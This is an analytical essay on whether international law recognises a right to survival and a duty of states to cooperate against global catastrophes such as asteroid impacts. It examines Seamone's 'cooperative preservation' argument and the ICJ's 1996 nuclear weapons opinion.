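# The right to survival and states' duty to cooperate against global catastrophes in international law

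## How international law binds states, and what a right to survival could mean

A right to survival, in international law, is a claimed legal entitlement to continue to exist. Its defenders ascribe it to individuals, peoples, states or humanity as a whole, and some argue that it obliges states to act together against dangers that no state can meet alone. Whether the law recognises such a right is a separate question from whether that right, or some other rule, requires states to cooperate.

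Suppose astronomers find an object a few hundred metres wide that may strike Earth in twelve years. The possible points of impact lie along a line across several countries, most of which have no rockets and few telescopes. A handful of other states could try to deflect the object. Does the law require them to try? If not, must they at least share their measurements of the orbit, consult the countries along the line, or negotiate about who pays? A state might owe one of these duties and not the others. Almost everyone would agree that a state able to help ought to do so, but to establish a legal duty, someone has to identify a rule that binds that state and show where the rule comes from.

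### Where the rules come from

No world parliament makes law for states, so lawyers looking for a rule usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' principal court. The Court decides disputes between states and answers legal questions from UN bodies. Under Article 38, reproduced in UC Law SF's *International Law Research Guide*, it is to apply treaties, custom (what states generally do and regard as legally required or permitted) and general principles of law "recognized by civilized nations". Court decisions and scholars' writings rank below these, as "subsidiary means" of determining the rules. The phrase "civilized nations" is dated because the list, as the International Court of Justice (2019) has noted, was drafted in 1920 for the Court's predecessor.

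Treaties are the easiest source of international law to work with because they are written down and each state chooses whether to join. Because joining is a choice, they bind only the states that have joined. If twenty states with space programmes joined a treaty on deflecting asteroids, a twenty-first that stayed out would owe nothing under it. States can also leave. The Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, had 195 parties in the summer of 2025, but the United States has since withdrawn, as The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN* reported. A duty that binds every state therefore has to come from a source other than treaties.

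Customary international law is the obvious candidate, because it is unwritten and binds states generally, including those that never signed a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets out the accepted method of proving it in an annex of sixteen conclusions by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works on codifying the law. The method requires separate proof that states have a general practice, meaning one that is widespread, representative and consistent, and that they follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice includes diplomatic letters, statutes, court rulings and operations on the ground, and sometimes a failure to act. It need not have lasted for any particular time.

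Neither state practice nor a belief that something is the law is enough alone to establish a rule of customary international law. Governments regularly lay out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) gives this example, and calls a belief that something is the law "mere aspiration" when there is no practice behind it.

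According to the commentary, practice that costs a state a good deal, or runs against its clear interests, is more likely to reflect a belief in legal duty. A government's sharing of telescope data is therefore weak evidence of such a belief if sharing costs little and serves its own interests. Paying for a mission to protect a distant country, and citing a legal obligation as the reason, would be much stronger evidence. The states most involved in an activity, or most concerned by the alleged rule, must also have taken part in the practice, and the Commission adds that this does not depend on how powerful they are. For asteroids, those would plausibly be the states able to launch a deflection mission, though all other states have an obvious interest too.

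Instances of practice must also be comparable, which is harder to show because large impacts are so rare that governments have hardly any record of responding to them. A lawyer arguing for a customary duty must rely on preparations or on how states have behaved in other disasters, and in the second case must show that cooperation over a flood or an epidemic is similar enough to count. A treaty rule may reflect existing custom, consolidate emerging custom, or prompt new custom. But states that obey a treaty because they joined it are not showing that they think the rule binds everyone, so the conduct of non-members is stronger evidence of custom. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a customary rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

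General principles of law, the remaining source, apply where neither treaty nor custom governs a matter, according to the Peace Palace Library. That makes them attractive to anyone arguing about an unprecedented danger. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) requires that a principle be recognized by the community of nations, and says that it may derive from national legal systems or "be formed within the international legal system". For the national kind, a lawyer must find a principle common to the world's various legal systems and then show that it can be transposed to relations between states. The second step is often the difficult one, because states, unlike citizens, have no government above them. The international kind is contested. In the debates on the draft, one Commission member asked for greater caution in positing that it exists at all. The Commission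 kept it and adopted the full set of conclusions on 27 April 2026, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

### Soft law and advisory opinions

Much of what states say to each other about global dangers is in declarations, guidelines and General Assembly resolutions, which lawyers call soft law. Soft law is not binding by itself. According to the International Law Commission, a resolution cannot by itself create customary law, but it can be evidence of what states take the law to be, or encourage a practice that later becomes a rule. Its value as evidence depends on the exact wording, the debate beforehand and the vote. The Commission treats votes against and abstentions as signs that states may not accept a rule as law, though it also notes that governments often vote for political reasons that have little to do with law.

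An advisory opinion has more authority, though it does not bind either. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on any legal question. On 29 March 2023 the Assembly asked what obligations states have to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow when they cause significant harm. The Court's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) records that 132 member states co-sponsored the request and that the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The judges heard states and international organisations over two weeks in December 2024 and delivered their opinion on 23 July 2025. They were unanimous on every formal conclusion, although eleven of the fourteen also signed separate opinions or declarations.

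The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) was addressed to the body that requested it and did not decide a case against any state. The Court cannot compel anyone to follow the opinion. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) describes it as an authoritative interpretation of rules that are themselves binding. Ignoring the opinion is not itself a breach, but a government that does so may well be violating those rules if the Court interpreted them correctly.

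Much therefore depends on whether the Court read the law correctly and did not make new law. One participant in the proceedings worried that the judges would legislate. The Court replied, quoting its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", but admitted that it must sometimes specify a rule's scope and note its general trend. That leaves it some discretion. According to the International Law Commission's guidance, the value of a judicial finding on custom depends on the quality of the reasoning and on how states receive it.

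States have given this opinion broad but incomplete support. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly backed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, in a resolution drafted by Vanuatu and other countries. Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States were among the opponents, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). All three are large producers of oil and gas, and their dissent carries more weight on a question of custom than their number alone would give it. But the Court had found that the rules already existed, so a state claiming the persistent objector exception would need evidence that it had objected before the 2026 vote. The Indian Express reported that judges had begun to cite the opinion in climate cases, but that it had little effect at the UN climate talks in Belém in 2025, where Saudi Arabia called its inclusion in the final texts a "red, red line".

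### The vocabulary of duties

Rules also differ in how much they require. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a particular outcome. Each party to the Paris Agreement, for example, must submit a national climate plan, and a party that submits none is in breach. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort. The same party must work to carry out its plan, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. The Court has cautioned that the two kinds of obligation are not strictly separate. For the asteroid, an obligation of result would require states to stop the impact, which no government could promise, while an obligation of conduct would require them to make a serious attempt.

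Due diligence is the standard for judging that attempt. A state must do what it reasonably can, and more is required when the risk is graver or the state has greater means. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces one formulation to the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, under which a state must make its best efforts to minimise the risk but does not guarantee that no harm will occur. A state that licenses a chemical works near its border and inspects it regularly may meet the standard even if a freak accident poisons the river downstream. How far the standard extends beyond such familiar settings is unsettled. The Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025 and discussed the first report on it over several meetings in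 June and July 2026.

An obligation *erga omnes* is owed to the international community as a whole, so any state may complain of a breach, whether or not the breach harmed it. The Court classed the duty to protect the climate as *erga omnes*, so a country with no losses of its own could demand that a polluting state stop, but could not claim compensation for itself.

*Jus cogens* covers the few rules that states may not depart from, even by agreement. If two governments signed a treaty to commit genocide, the treaty would be void. To qualify, a rule must be accepted as non-derogable by "a very large and representative majority of States", a demanding test set out in the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). The Commission adds that every *jus cogens* rule gives rise to obligations *erga omnes*, which are owed to everyone. It does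 not claim the reverse, and states can change some duties owed to everyone by treaty. The Commission's annex names eight *jus cogens* rules, among them the prohibitions of aggression and genocide and the right of self-determination. A right to survival is not listed, but the Commission describes the list as non-exhaustive, so the omission does not rule one out.

### Four holders, two kinds of danger

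A legal right to survival is ambiguous because at least four different things could hold it. A person survives by staying alive. A people, meaning a group with a shared identity, survives if the group lasts, even after terrible losses. A state is a legal entity and can persist under conditions that would end a community. The ICJ took the view that a state which loses one of its constituent elements, as an island state might through rising seas, would not necessarily cease to be a state. Humanity survives as long as enough people live somewhere. The request for the ICJ's climate opinion covered several of these, asking about consequences for states and for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations".

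Very different events would engage these rights. An object that destroyed one city would kill many individuals but probably leave every state and people in existence. A larger one might wipe out a small country and its people without threatening the species. Only an impact on the scale of the one that ended the dinosaurs would threaten individuals, peoples, states and humanity at once. Anyone who argues from the extinction of humanity to a duty to protect one city therefore needs to justify changing the right-holder from humanity to individuals.

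The source of the danger also matters. When a danger comes from human activity, such as greenhouse gas emissions or an accident in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, the activity usually takes place on a state's territory or under its control, and a lawyer can ask whether that state took proper care. Natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions do not begin with an activity that a state controls, so a legal duty to do something about them would have to be a duty to protect or assist. Such a duty goes further than a duty to refrain from harm, and rules written for pollution do not automatically carry over. Even the strongest cooperation clause in the Commission's work on *jus cogens*, which requires states to cooperate to end serious breaches of those rules, applies only when a state has committed such a breach. The two kinds of danger can overlap. If a government tried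 to deflect an asteroid and made matters worse, its own conduct would become part of the cause.

A people's right to survive would not by itself oblige whoever is able to save it to do so. The ICJ's *Asylum* case shows why. The Court considered a claimed customary right of embassies to grant refuge to fugitives, with the granting state alone deciding whether the fugitive's offence was political. Evidence that states had often granted asylum was not enough to establish this custom. The evidence also had to show that they did so as a right of their own and that the territorial states respected it "as a duty incumbent on them", and the Court found that it did not.

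For example, a woman living in an asteroid's path may well have a right to life that her own government must protect through warnings, shelters and evacuation. That gives her a claim on her government, but none on a spacefaring state on the other side of the world unless a further rule places a duty on that state, towards her or her country. Her government is in a similar position. It may have a right to defend its territory against the asteroid, in the sense that nobody may lawfully stop it from trying, but that right doesn't oblige other states to help. In 2002 Evan Seamone tried to close this gap with an argument for "cooperative preservation". He started from what a state owes its own people and asked what follows when the state cannot provide it alone.

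## The argument from self-preservation to a duty to cooperate

In 2002 most of the law on cross-border disasters dealt with fault. A court could decide who should pay for an oil spill, but nobody is to blame for an asteroid, and a judgment after the impact would come too late. Seamone (2002), in *When Wishing on a Star Just Won't Do*, therefore looked for a duty that would bind governments beforehand. Astronomers had begun to catalogue the larger objects whose orbits come near Earth, but he found almost no plans for what governments would do after a sighting. Nobody had settled who would leave a threatened area first, who would distribute supplies or who would manage refugees at the borders. In his view, goodwill had not filled this gap because governments set it aside when it conflicts with their narrower interests. He therefore tried to derive a duty to cooperate from self-preservation,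 which every government already pursues.

The argument is spread over about twenty pages. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. No treaty covers the impact of an asteroid or comet on Earth.
2. Customary international law does not cover it either, because states have committed themselves to little beyond cataloguing objects in space.
3. General principles of law can supply a binding rule where treaties and custom run out.
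4. Every state has a duty to preserve itself and its members.
5. A state's authority to govern rests on its ability to keep its people alive.
6. Some dangers are so great that no state can protect its people from them alone.

Conclusion: states must cooperate against such dangers, and must do so before the danger materialises.

Seamone calls the resulting duty "cooperative preservation". He holds that where joint planning is the only way to limit the harm, the duty to collaborate overrides a state's right to limit its own part in the effort. The premises about treaties and custom are large concessions, because the argument can then no longer rely on the two sources a court would turn to first. It therefore depends on whether a general principle with this content exists.

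### To whom a state owes its own preservation

Emer de Vattel was a Swiss jurist whose *The Law of Nations* (1758) long served diplomats as a handbook. In the passage Seamone quotes, Vattel argues that people form a state by exchanging promises. Each person promises the others to promote the general welfare, and the group promises to protect each person. They can keep these promises only while their association lasts, so "every nation is obliged to perform the duty of self-preservation" and must also preserve its members. Seamone stresses that this is a positive duty, which a government cannot meet just by leaving its citizens alone.

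The duty arises from promises among the members, so the right to claim its performance belongs to them. A foreign government was not party to those promises, and nothing in the passage gives it a right to complain when a state neglects its own defences, let alone a right to be rescued.

Vattel's doctrine on foreigners would have served Seamone better. In the second book of the same treatise, Vattel wrote that a nation owes help to others in real need, so far as it can give it without neglecting its duties to itself. But he classed these "offices of humanity" as imperfect duties. A nation in trouble may ask for help, but the nation it asks judges for itself whether it can give it, and may not be compelled if it refuses. Thomas Aquinas, cited in Seamone's footnotes, goes further and holds that a person in extreme necessity may use what belongs to others. This gives the needy a claim on strangers,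 but it is a moral rule about individuals and their property, and Seamone wanted a firmer basis than morality.

To extend a state's duty from its own people to other states, Seamone relies on the *Island of Palmas* award of 1928. The arbitrator, Max Huber, awarded an island claimed by both the United States and the Netherlands to the Netherlands, which had long exercised authority there. He wrote that sovereignty over territory carries a duty "to protect within the territory the rights of other States", including their right to integrity and the rights of their nationals. Seamone introduces the passage as a statement that nations must work together against threats that could devastate any of them.

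Huber's words do not go that far. Unlike Vattel's duty, his is owed to other states, but a state has to perform it only inside its own territory. A government that holds an island must protect the foreigners living there and must not let anyone use it to injure a neighbour. Lawyers now treat this as one origin of the duty of prevention. But an asteroid comes from no state's territory. Seamone replies that when whole populations are fleeing across borders, the entire Earth becomes the protected space. Yet for Huber, sovereignty divides that space among states and makes each responsible for its own part. Holding every state responsible for the whole Earth would require a separate argument.

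### Self-preservation as an excuse

Seamone calls Thomas Hobbes's theory perhaps the strongest support for an inalienable right to preservation. In the passage Seamone quotes from *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines the right of nature as each man's liberty to use his own power to preserve his own life, by whatever means he judges best. This liberty places no duty on anyone else, so if two people in the state of nature need the same loaf, each is free to take it. People leave the state of nature by submitting to a sovereign who protects them, and Seamone fairly infers that a government which cannot keep its people alive has lost the basis of its authority. But Hobbes thought that sovereigns themselves remain in the state of nature towards one another, since no common power stands above them. Applied to states, his theory therefore allows each to save itself without obliging it to save the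 others.

The German historian Friedrich Meinecke wrote about *raison d'état*, the idea that a state's own needs should guide its conduct. Seamone takes from him the claim that all states share an impulse of self-preservation. He also quotes the introduction to the English edition, where the editor describes a striving for security "at any price" and compares condemning it to condemning a leopard for its spots. This may well describe how states behave, but it is a poor foundation for a duty to others, because a state that seeks its own security at any price will cooperate only as long as cooperation serves that security.

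International lawyers have a further reason to be wary of self-preservation. Many nineteenth-century writers treated it as a fundamental right that could excuse a state for breaking other rules, even the rule against invading a neighbour that had done it no wrong. *The Duty to "Expect the Unexpected"* (Seamone, 2003), a sequel to the first article, cites one of them with approval, the American jurist Henry Wheaton, whose 1836 treatise called the right "absolute". Because each state judged for itself when its existence was at stake, rules subject to this excuse did little to restrain states. On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to the Reichstag that the invasion of neutral Belgium was contrary to international law, but defended it by saying that necessity knows no law. In 1945 the UN Charter replaced this open-ended excuse with a general ban on force,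 with exceptions for self-defence against an armed attack and for action authorised by the Security Council.

A narrower plea of necessity has survived. It may excuse an otherwise unlawful act that was the only way to avert a grave peril, but the peril must be "actual and not merely apprehended", a phrase Seamone takes from Bin Cheng's 1953 study of general principles. Seamone suggests that an asteroid might qualify if its impact would be so large that only planning in advance could help.

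The old excuse and cooperative preservation start from the same premise but can lead to opposite conclusions. A state on the predicted line of impact that had its own rocket could preserve itself by shifting the object slightly, so that it fell on the next country along the line. Seamone partly recognises this problem. He concedes in a footnote that some general principles, taken in isolation, favour a state's freedom to do what its own welfare requires in exceptional circumstances, whatever its treaties provide in general terms. He answers that principles of necessity may also count against a state that closes its borders to others in need. They may, but he does not explain why this consideration should prevail over the first.

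### Skylab and the duty to warn

Seamone's main modern evidence is the fall of Skylab, an American space station that NASA had launched without planning for its return. In 1979 its orbit was decaying and nobody knew where the pieces would land. At a congressional hearing, Representative John Burton suggested to NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, that if the station looked likely to fall on India, NASA could adjust its orbit, and it might then fall on America. Frosch agreed and said the aim was to reduce the chance of injury "to a human being anywhere". NASA and the State Department also planned to send teams to any affected country that accepted American help. Seamone considers this perhaps the most potent instance of an international duty of preservation guiding a government's decisions, and argues that the duty did not come from a treaty.

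The United States, however, had put Skylab in orbit. The Liability Convention of 1972 already made a launching state pay for damage that its space objects caused on the ground, whether or not it was at fault, so the United States had good reason to avoid damaging foreign cities. Seamone admits in a footnote that responsibility for the launch was surely part of the motive, but still treats Frosch's answer as a commitment to general principles. In the exchange that Seamone reproduces, Frosch describes NASA's approach but does not say that international law required it. Burton doubted that NASA had much of a plan. He thought that NASA could not control the station and would "keep their fingers crossed".

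A better precedent would be a case in which a state accepted some risk or burden to spare foreigners from a danger it had no part in creating. Seamone offers the 2001 descent of Mir, the Russian space station. Japan activated its emergency personnel, Australia drew up detailed contingency plans, and officials counted more than 80 countries that had expressed an interest in the re-entry. Mir is a better example than Skylab because none of these governments had launched it. But a government that readies its own emergency services against falling debris is protecting its own people, so all of this conduct can be explained without supposing that any of these governments owed the others anything.

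The evidence on warnings is much stronger because it concerns what states owe each other. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British ships about mines in its waters. In 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, states concluded a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that may affect other countries. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which is soft law, extends the idea to natural disasters likely to cause sudden harm to another state's environment. In 2002 Seamone adopted another scholar's view that a customary duty to notify states of a transnational disaster existed "beyond reasonable dispute", and in 2003 he said, more cautiously, that such a duty arguably exists. If it does, applying it to a government whose astronomers have found an object on a collision course with Earth would be only a small extension.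 Seamone notes that some scholars read *Corfu Channel* as covering only dangers within a state's own territory, so the case alone cannot settle the matter.

Seamone points out that a warning is possible only if somebody has seen the object, and that it does not stop the object. For a duty to do more, he turns to the principles on nuclear power sources in space that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1992. If a satellite carrying a reactor is about to fall, these principles call on all states with the relevant technical capability, not only the launching state, to help an affected state as far as possible if it asks. This is very nearly the duty needed for asteroids. Seamone describes the principle in his main text as "requiring" states to limit the harm, but he notes in the footnote to the same sentence that the principles are non-binding, so they cannot supply the rule he was looking for.

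He also cites the International Law Commission's 1994 draft articles on international rivers, which oblige states to take measures against harmful conditions, whether natural or man-made. The articles are a useful example of a legal duty that covers natural hazards. However, the duty applies only to states that share a river, and they may perform it "individually or jointly", so cooperation is one of two options.

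### The test for a general principle

Seamone wrote before there was an agreed method for proving a general principle of law, as the International Law Commission's first report on the subject dates from 2019 (International Law Commission, 2026). The Commission supports his argument in part, because it accepts that general principles can create substantive rights and obligations. But the gap he finds in treaties and custom does not prove that a principle exists to fill it.

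For a principle drawn from national law, the Commission requires a "wide and representative" comparison of legal systems, covering the legislation and court decisions of the world's different regions. The closest Seamone's article comes to this is a survey of constitutions. He cites seven American states and more than twenty countries, from Norway to Sri Lanka, whose constitutions protect the environment in some form. The geographic range is quite respectable, but earlier in the article he distinguishes the right to survival, which he considers ancient and limited to bare essentials such as air, water, food and shelter, from a newer and vaguer right to a good environment. The constitutional clauses concern the newer right, yet he relies on them to show that the older one still exists.

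This move is partly defensible. A constitution that guarantees clean air must also guarantee breathable air, so the wider right plausibly contains the narrower one. The clauses are therefore some evidence that many states accept a duty to secure the essentials of life, but recent clauses cannot show that the duty is ancient. Seamone does cite older evidence, but it is poor support for a human right to survive. He cites an account of ancient Greece in which governors were promoted or punished according to the condition of the land, "regardless of the well being of its people". The Commission gives particular weight to scholars' views that coincide across different legal systems and regions, but Vattel, Hobbes and Meinecke were all Europeans, and only Vattel was writing as an international lawyer.

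Even if all national legal systems oblige governments to protect their people from grave dangers, that principle must still be transposed to the international legal system. The chair of the International Law Commission's drafting committee explained in May 2025 that transposition depends on whether a principle can serve a regulatory function in that system. It is hard to see what function this one would serve. A government protects the people over whom it has authority, and no state has that kind of authority over another. If the principle is transposed unchanged, it requires each state to protect its own people, which does not support Seamone's argument. Extending it to require each state to protect everyone else's people too would make it a different principle from the one national systems share.

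The duty to help strangers in some national laws might be a better basis for a duty to cooperate than self-preservation. German and French criminal law punish a bystander who could safely help a person in danger and does not. Seamone mentions such "Good Samaritan" laws in 2003, but only as one of several examples of how societies preserve themselves. Applied to states, the rule would cover a spacefaring country outside the asteroid's path, which self-preservation does not. But English law and most American states impose no general duty on bystanders to rescue, so the rule is hard to present as common to national legal systems. A lawyer could perhaps find a common core in narrower situations, such as rescue at sea, but Seamone did not make that argument.

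A principle counts as a general principle formed within the international legal system if the community of nations recognises it as "intrinsic" to that system. Unlike custom, this does not require proof of a general practice, which makes the category attractive to anyone arguing from unprecedented events. One might argue that a system of states presupposes the continued existence of states and their populations. But Bjorge, in *General Principles of Law Formed Within the International Legal System*, describes an "inordinate amount of controversy" about whether the category exists. The Czech Republic objected in written comments to the International Law Commission that the conclusions simply presume such principles exist, and Weinem (2026), in *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?*, reports that states and scholars still disagree about the method. Members of the Commission's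 drafting committee wanted solid examples clearly grounded in practice, even if that left only a few.

Seamone's own test for a general principle creates a problem for his argument. He writes that to establish a general duty to prevent impacts, nations must adopt practices aimed at survival and commit themselves to pursue that aim collectively. But he found no such collective commitment when he ruled out custom. In 2003 he says that duties to detect an object or to help its victims would have to come from general principles "because nations have not acted in the same manner previously". The requirements for general principles differ from those for custom, but states must still have recognised the principle in some way.

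### Civil defence and a joint command

In his 2003 article, Seamone turns from whether governments must prepare to how much preparation the law can demand for a disaster nobody can date. He begins with what American lawyers call the police power, a state's inherent authority to protect health and safety, which has justified quarantines and the demolition of buildings to stop a fire from spreading. He then discusses *Ducey v. United States*, a case about a flash flood on federal recreational land. The flood was seven times greater than officials had projected, and the trial court found that they could not have foreseen it. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in 1987. In its view, the government knew that a life-threatening "100-year flood" was long overdue, so it had a duty to warn visitors and take the precautions a reasonable private landowner would have taken.

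*Ducey* is a good answer to the objection that asteroids are too unpredictable for anyone to have legal duties about them. A government may have to prepare for a type of disaster it can foresee, even if it doesn't know when one will come. *Ducey* is less helpful on who owes duties to whom, because the court applied American tort law to a landowner and the people on its land, and a Nevada landowner owes nothing to visitors on land in another country.

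Seamone's other model is American civil defence, the programme of preparing citizens for nuclear attack. He uses decisions by courts in New Jersey, Massachusetts and New York from the 1940s to the 1960s to argue that governments must plan even for threats they cannot foresee in detail. The earlier article adds that officials adopted "all-hazards" planning in the 1970s on the theory that a town ready for a nuclear attack would also cope better with hurricanes and floods. It also acknowledges the best-known criticism of such plans, made by Lee Clarke in a book on disaster planning, that many are "fantasy documents", written to reassure an audience and useless in an actual catastrophe. A duty to have a plan is therefore easy to satisfy on paper, which is one reason Seamone wants governments to test their plans in simulation exercises.

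He draws four rules from these materials for national and international action. Governments should pursue a common objective, even if only one region is in danger. They should take precautions before the threat is actual. Small groups should be able to act quickly, without waiting for a legislature or the UN General Assembly. Exceptional measures should be kept for exceptional threats. He proposes a "unified command" to put these rules into practice, supplemented by regional agreements. A joint operations center would issue binding regulations, oversee the work and give guidance. He would take sole responsibility away from the UN committees on space, which he thinks are ill-suited to immediate action. He wants the new body to learn from people who have rehearsed nuclear accidents, fought forest fires across borders and contained epidemics.

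This is a sensible design for managing an emergency, and speed would matter a great deal if astronomers found an object only weeks before impact. The legal gap is that a center can issue binding regulations only if states have given it that power, which normally takes a treaty. Seamone's 2002 article had likewise ended by suggesting that the United Nations might develop a convention on asteroids and transnational disasters. States that already owed each other a full duty of cooperative preservation might still want a treaty to work out the details. But they would have to agree to the regulations, the command structure and presumably how to share the costs, whereas in his account the general principle was supposed to bind them without such agreement.

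### What a state must do when it cannot protect its people alone

Much of the argument holds in a more modest form. If the law obliges a government to protect certain people from a danger, and it cannot do so without help that may be available, it must make a serious attempt to get that help. For example, a government without telescopes whose territory lay in the path of an asteroid would have to ask for orbital data, join any existing warning network and negotiate evacuation routes with its neighbours. If it refused all foreign contact, it would breach its existing duty to protect people there. The duty to seek help is an obligation of conduct, because a government can try to cooperate but cannot guarantee another's consent.

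The argument from self-preservation applies most strongly to the states that need help, which are often those with the least to offer. A spacefaring state outside an incoming object's path can preserve itself by doing nothing. Seamone's best reply is that until astronomers have found the object, any country might be in its path, so every government has a reason to share the cost of looking for it and to plan with the others. That is a good argument for joint surveys and for rules agreed in advance, but it weakens once the path is known, which is when somebody has to launch the rocket. If the object is large enough to ruin harvests everywhere, every state still has an interest in stopping it. But smaller impacts are much more frequent, and most governments will learn quite early that their own territory is safe from them.

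A common interest in survival does not by itself create a legal duty to cooperate. A government may decide that the risk is too small to spend money on, and it can be badly wrong without breaking any rule. Neither Vattel's treatise alone nor states' general desire to survive can create such a duty. A treaty that obliges a government to protect life could create one, and refusing all cooperation might then be a breach, though only towards the people the treaty covers.

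## The survival of the state

A right to survival appears in international case law as a right of states. The International Court of Justice (1996) referred to it in answering the General Assembly's question of whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The reference is only part of one sentence, late in the Court's reasoning, and is hard to judge without the argument before it.

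The Court first looked for a rule specifically against nuclear weapons. It found treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons outright, but only partial limits on nuclear ones, such as the treaty that prohibits their use in Latin America. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many governments saw this as evidence of a legal prohibition. Others replied that the circumstances that might justify using one had fortunately not arisen. The Court found states too divided to infer a shared belief that the law forbids it, so it found no ban in customary law either.

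The Court then turned to humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight. Armies must not attack civilians, use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, or cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. No state that appeared before the Court claimed to be exempt from these rules. The Court thought that using nuclear weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules, but it was not certain that every use would break them. The United Kingdom had given the example of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas.

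The Court added that it could not lose sight of the "fundamental right of every State to survival", and "thus" of a state's right to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter when its survival is at stake. It also noted the policy of deterrence, which many states had followed for decades. It concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not say whether their threat or use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's very survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these conclusions, and the President, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt them.

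The Court did not define survival. A government might believe its state's survival is at stake when an enemy is about to kill most of the population, or when an enemy is about to annex the country but leave the population alive. An article about the opinion, *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), describes state survival as an ambiguous and legally troubling justification for using nuclear weapons.

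The Court also cited no state practice or *opinio juris* for the right, though it had just demanded both from the states that alleged a ban. This omission is defensible if survival is merely the reason why the Charter preserves self-defence, because the right then needs no separate proof. But then the right adds nothing to self-defence and has all the same limits. It could make a difference only if it went further than self-defence, and the Court gave no source for a right that does.

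### Seven votes to seven

The general finding and the clause about survival stood in one paragraph, so the judges had to vote on them together. Reinicke (2025) calls the result "splintered", and the seven who voted against did so for very different reasons. Shigeru Oda thought that the Court should not have answered the question. Abdul Koroma wrote that any use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. Stephen Schwebel argued in the *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (1996) that fifty years of state practice supported the legality of nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Gilbert Guillaume thought that the Court should have said openly that deterrence is lawful when a state's vital interests are at stake.

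The *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996) gives the right to survival its widest scope. Guillaume argued that no legal system could deprive one of its subjects of the right to defend its own existence. A state that could survive only by using a nuclear weapon would therefore have a kind of "absolute defence", similar to one that he said exists in all systems of criminal law. He added that, since the Court had found no rule for that situation, states remained free to act as they chose.

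The comparison with criminal law fits killing an attacker better than using a weapon that would probably also kill civilians and people in neutral countries. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murdering a cabin boy they then ate, even though they might otherwise have starved. English law, at least, may require a person to die rather than kill someone who poses no threat.

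Bedjaoui, whose vote carried the conclusion, disagreed with Guillaume about whether the clause permits anything at all. In the *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (1996), he insisted that the Court had not left open the possibility that nuclear weapons are legal. The Court's predecessor had held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that states may do what international law does not prohibit. Bedjaoui wrote that the 1996 Court had found the use of nuclear weapons neither legal nor illegal, and that states could not infer any freedom from that.

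Carl-August Fleischhauer voted with Bedjaoui but came closer to Guillaume on the substance. In the *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (1996) he treated humanitarian law and self-defence as rules of equal rank, with no rule determining which prevails. He inferred that a nuclear response could remain lawful as a last resort against an attack that threatened a state's existence, although the margin was "extremely narrow". He also suggested that a general principle of law might support the same conclusion, because no legal system may demand the suicide of one of its subjects.

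This is the closest any of these judges came to the kind of general principle Seamone needed. But Fleischhauer did not compare national legal systems to prove it, and his principle concerns only what the law may require of the state in danger and places no duty on any other state.

In her dissenting opinion (1996), Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had declared a *non liquet*, a finding that the law has no answer. Rules often conflict, she wrote, and a judge must decide which applies and explain why. She added that the nuclear powers had themselves accepted that any lawful use must comply with humanitarian law. By declining to rule, the Court left open the possibility that a use which violated humanitarian law might still be lawful, a position no nuclear power had argued for. This is probably the most damaging criticism, because lawyers can accept it whatever they think of nuclear weapons.

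The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) objects that the Court invented a category called "survival of the State" and made it an exception to the Charter. Koroma saw this as a return to the old excuse of self-preservation. He also worried about who would decide whether a state's survival is at stake. If the legality of a nuclear strike depends on that question, and the Court will not say more, each government is likely to judge for itself. The Nuremberg tribunal rejected such self-judgment in 1946, holding that claims of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation or adjudication.

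### A right to act, without a right to help

The right to survival in the Court's 1996 opinion operates through self-defence, whatever its exact scope. Article 51 of the UN Charter applies when an armed attack occurs. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council. Asteroids and rising seas are not armed attacks, so the Court's statement would be of very little help to a state facing either.

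Even in a war, the right doesn't oblige other states to help. The Charter also preserves collective self-defence, but this only permits a state to help the victim of an attack, and only if the victim asks. States that want a firmer promise have to negotiate one, and even that may be weak. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an attack on one NATO member counts as an attack on all, but each member takes "such action as it deems necessary".

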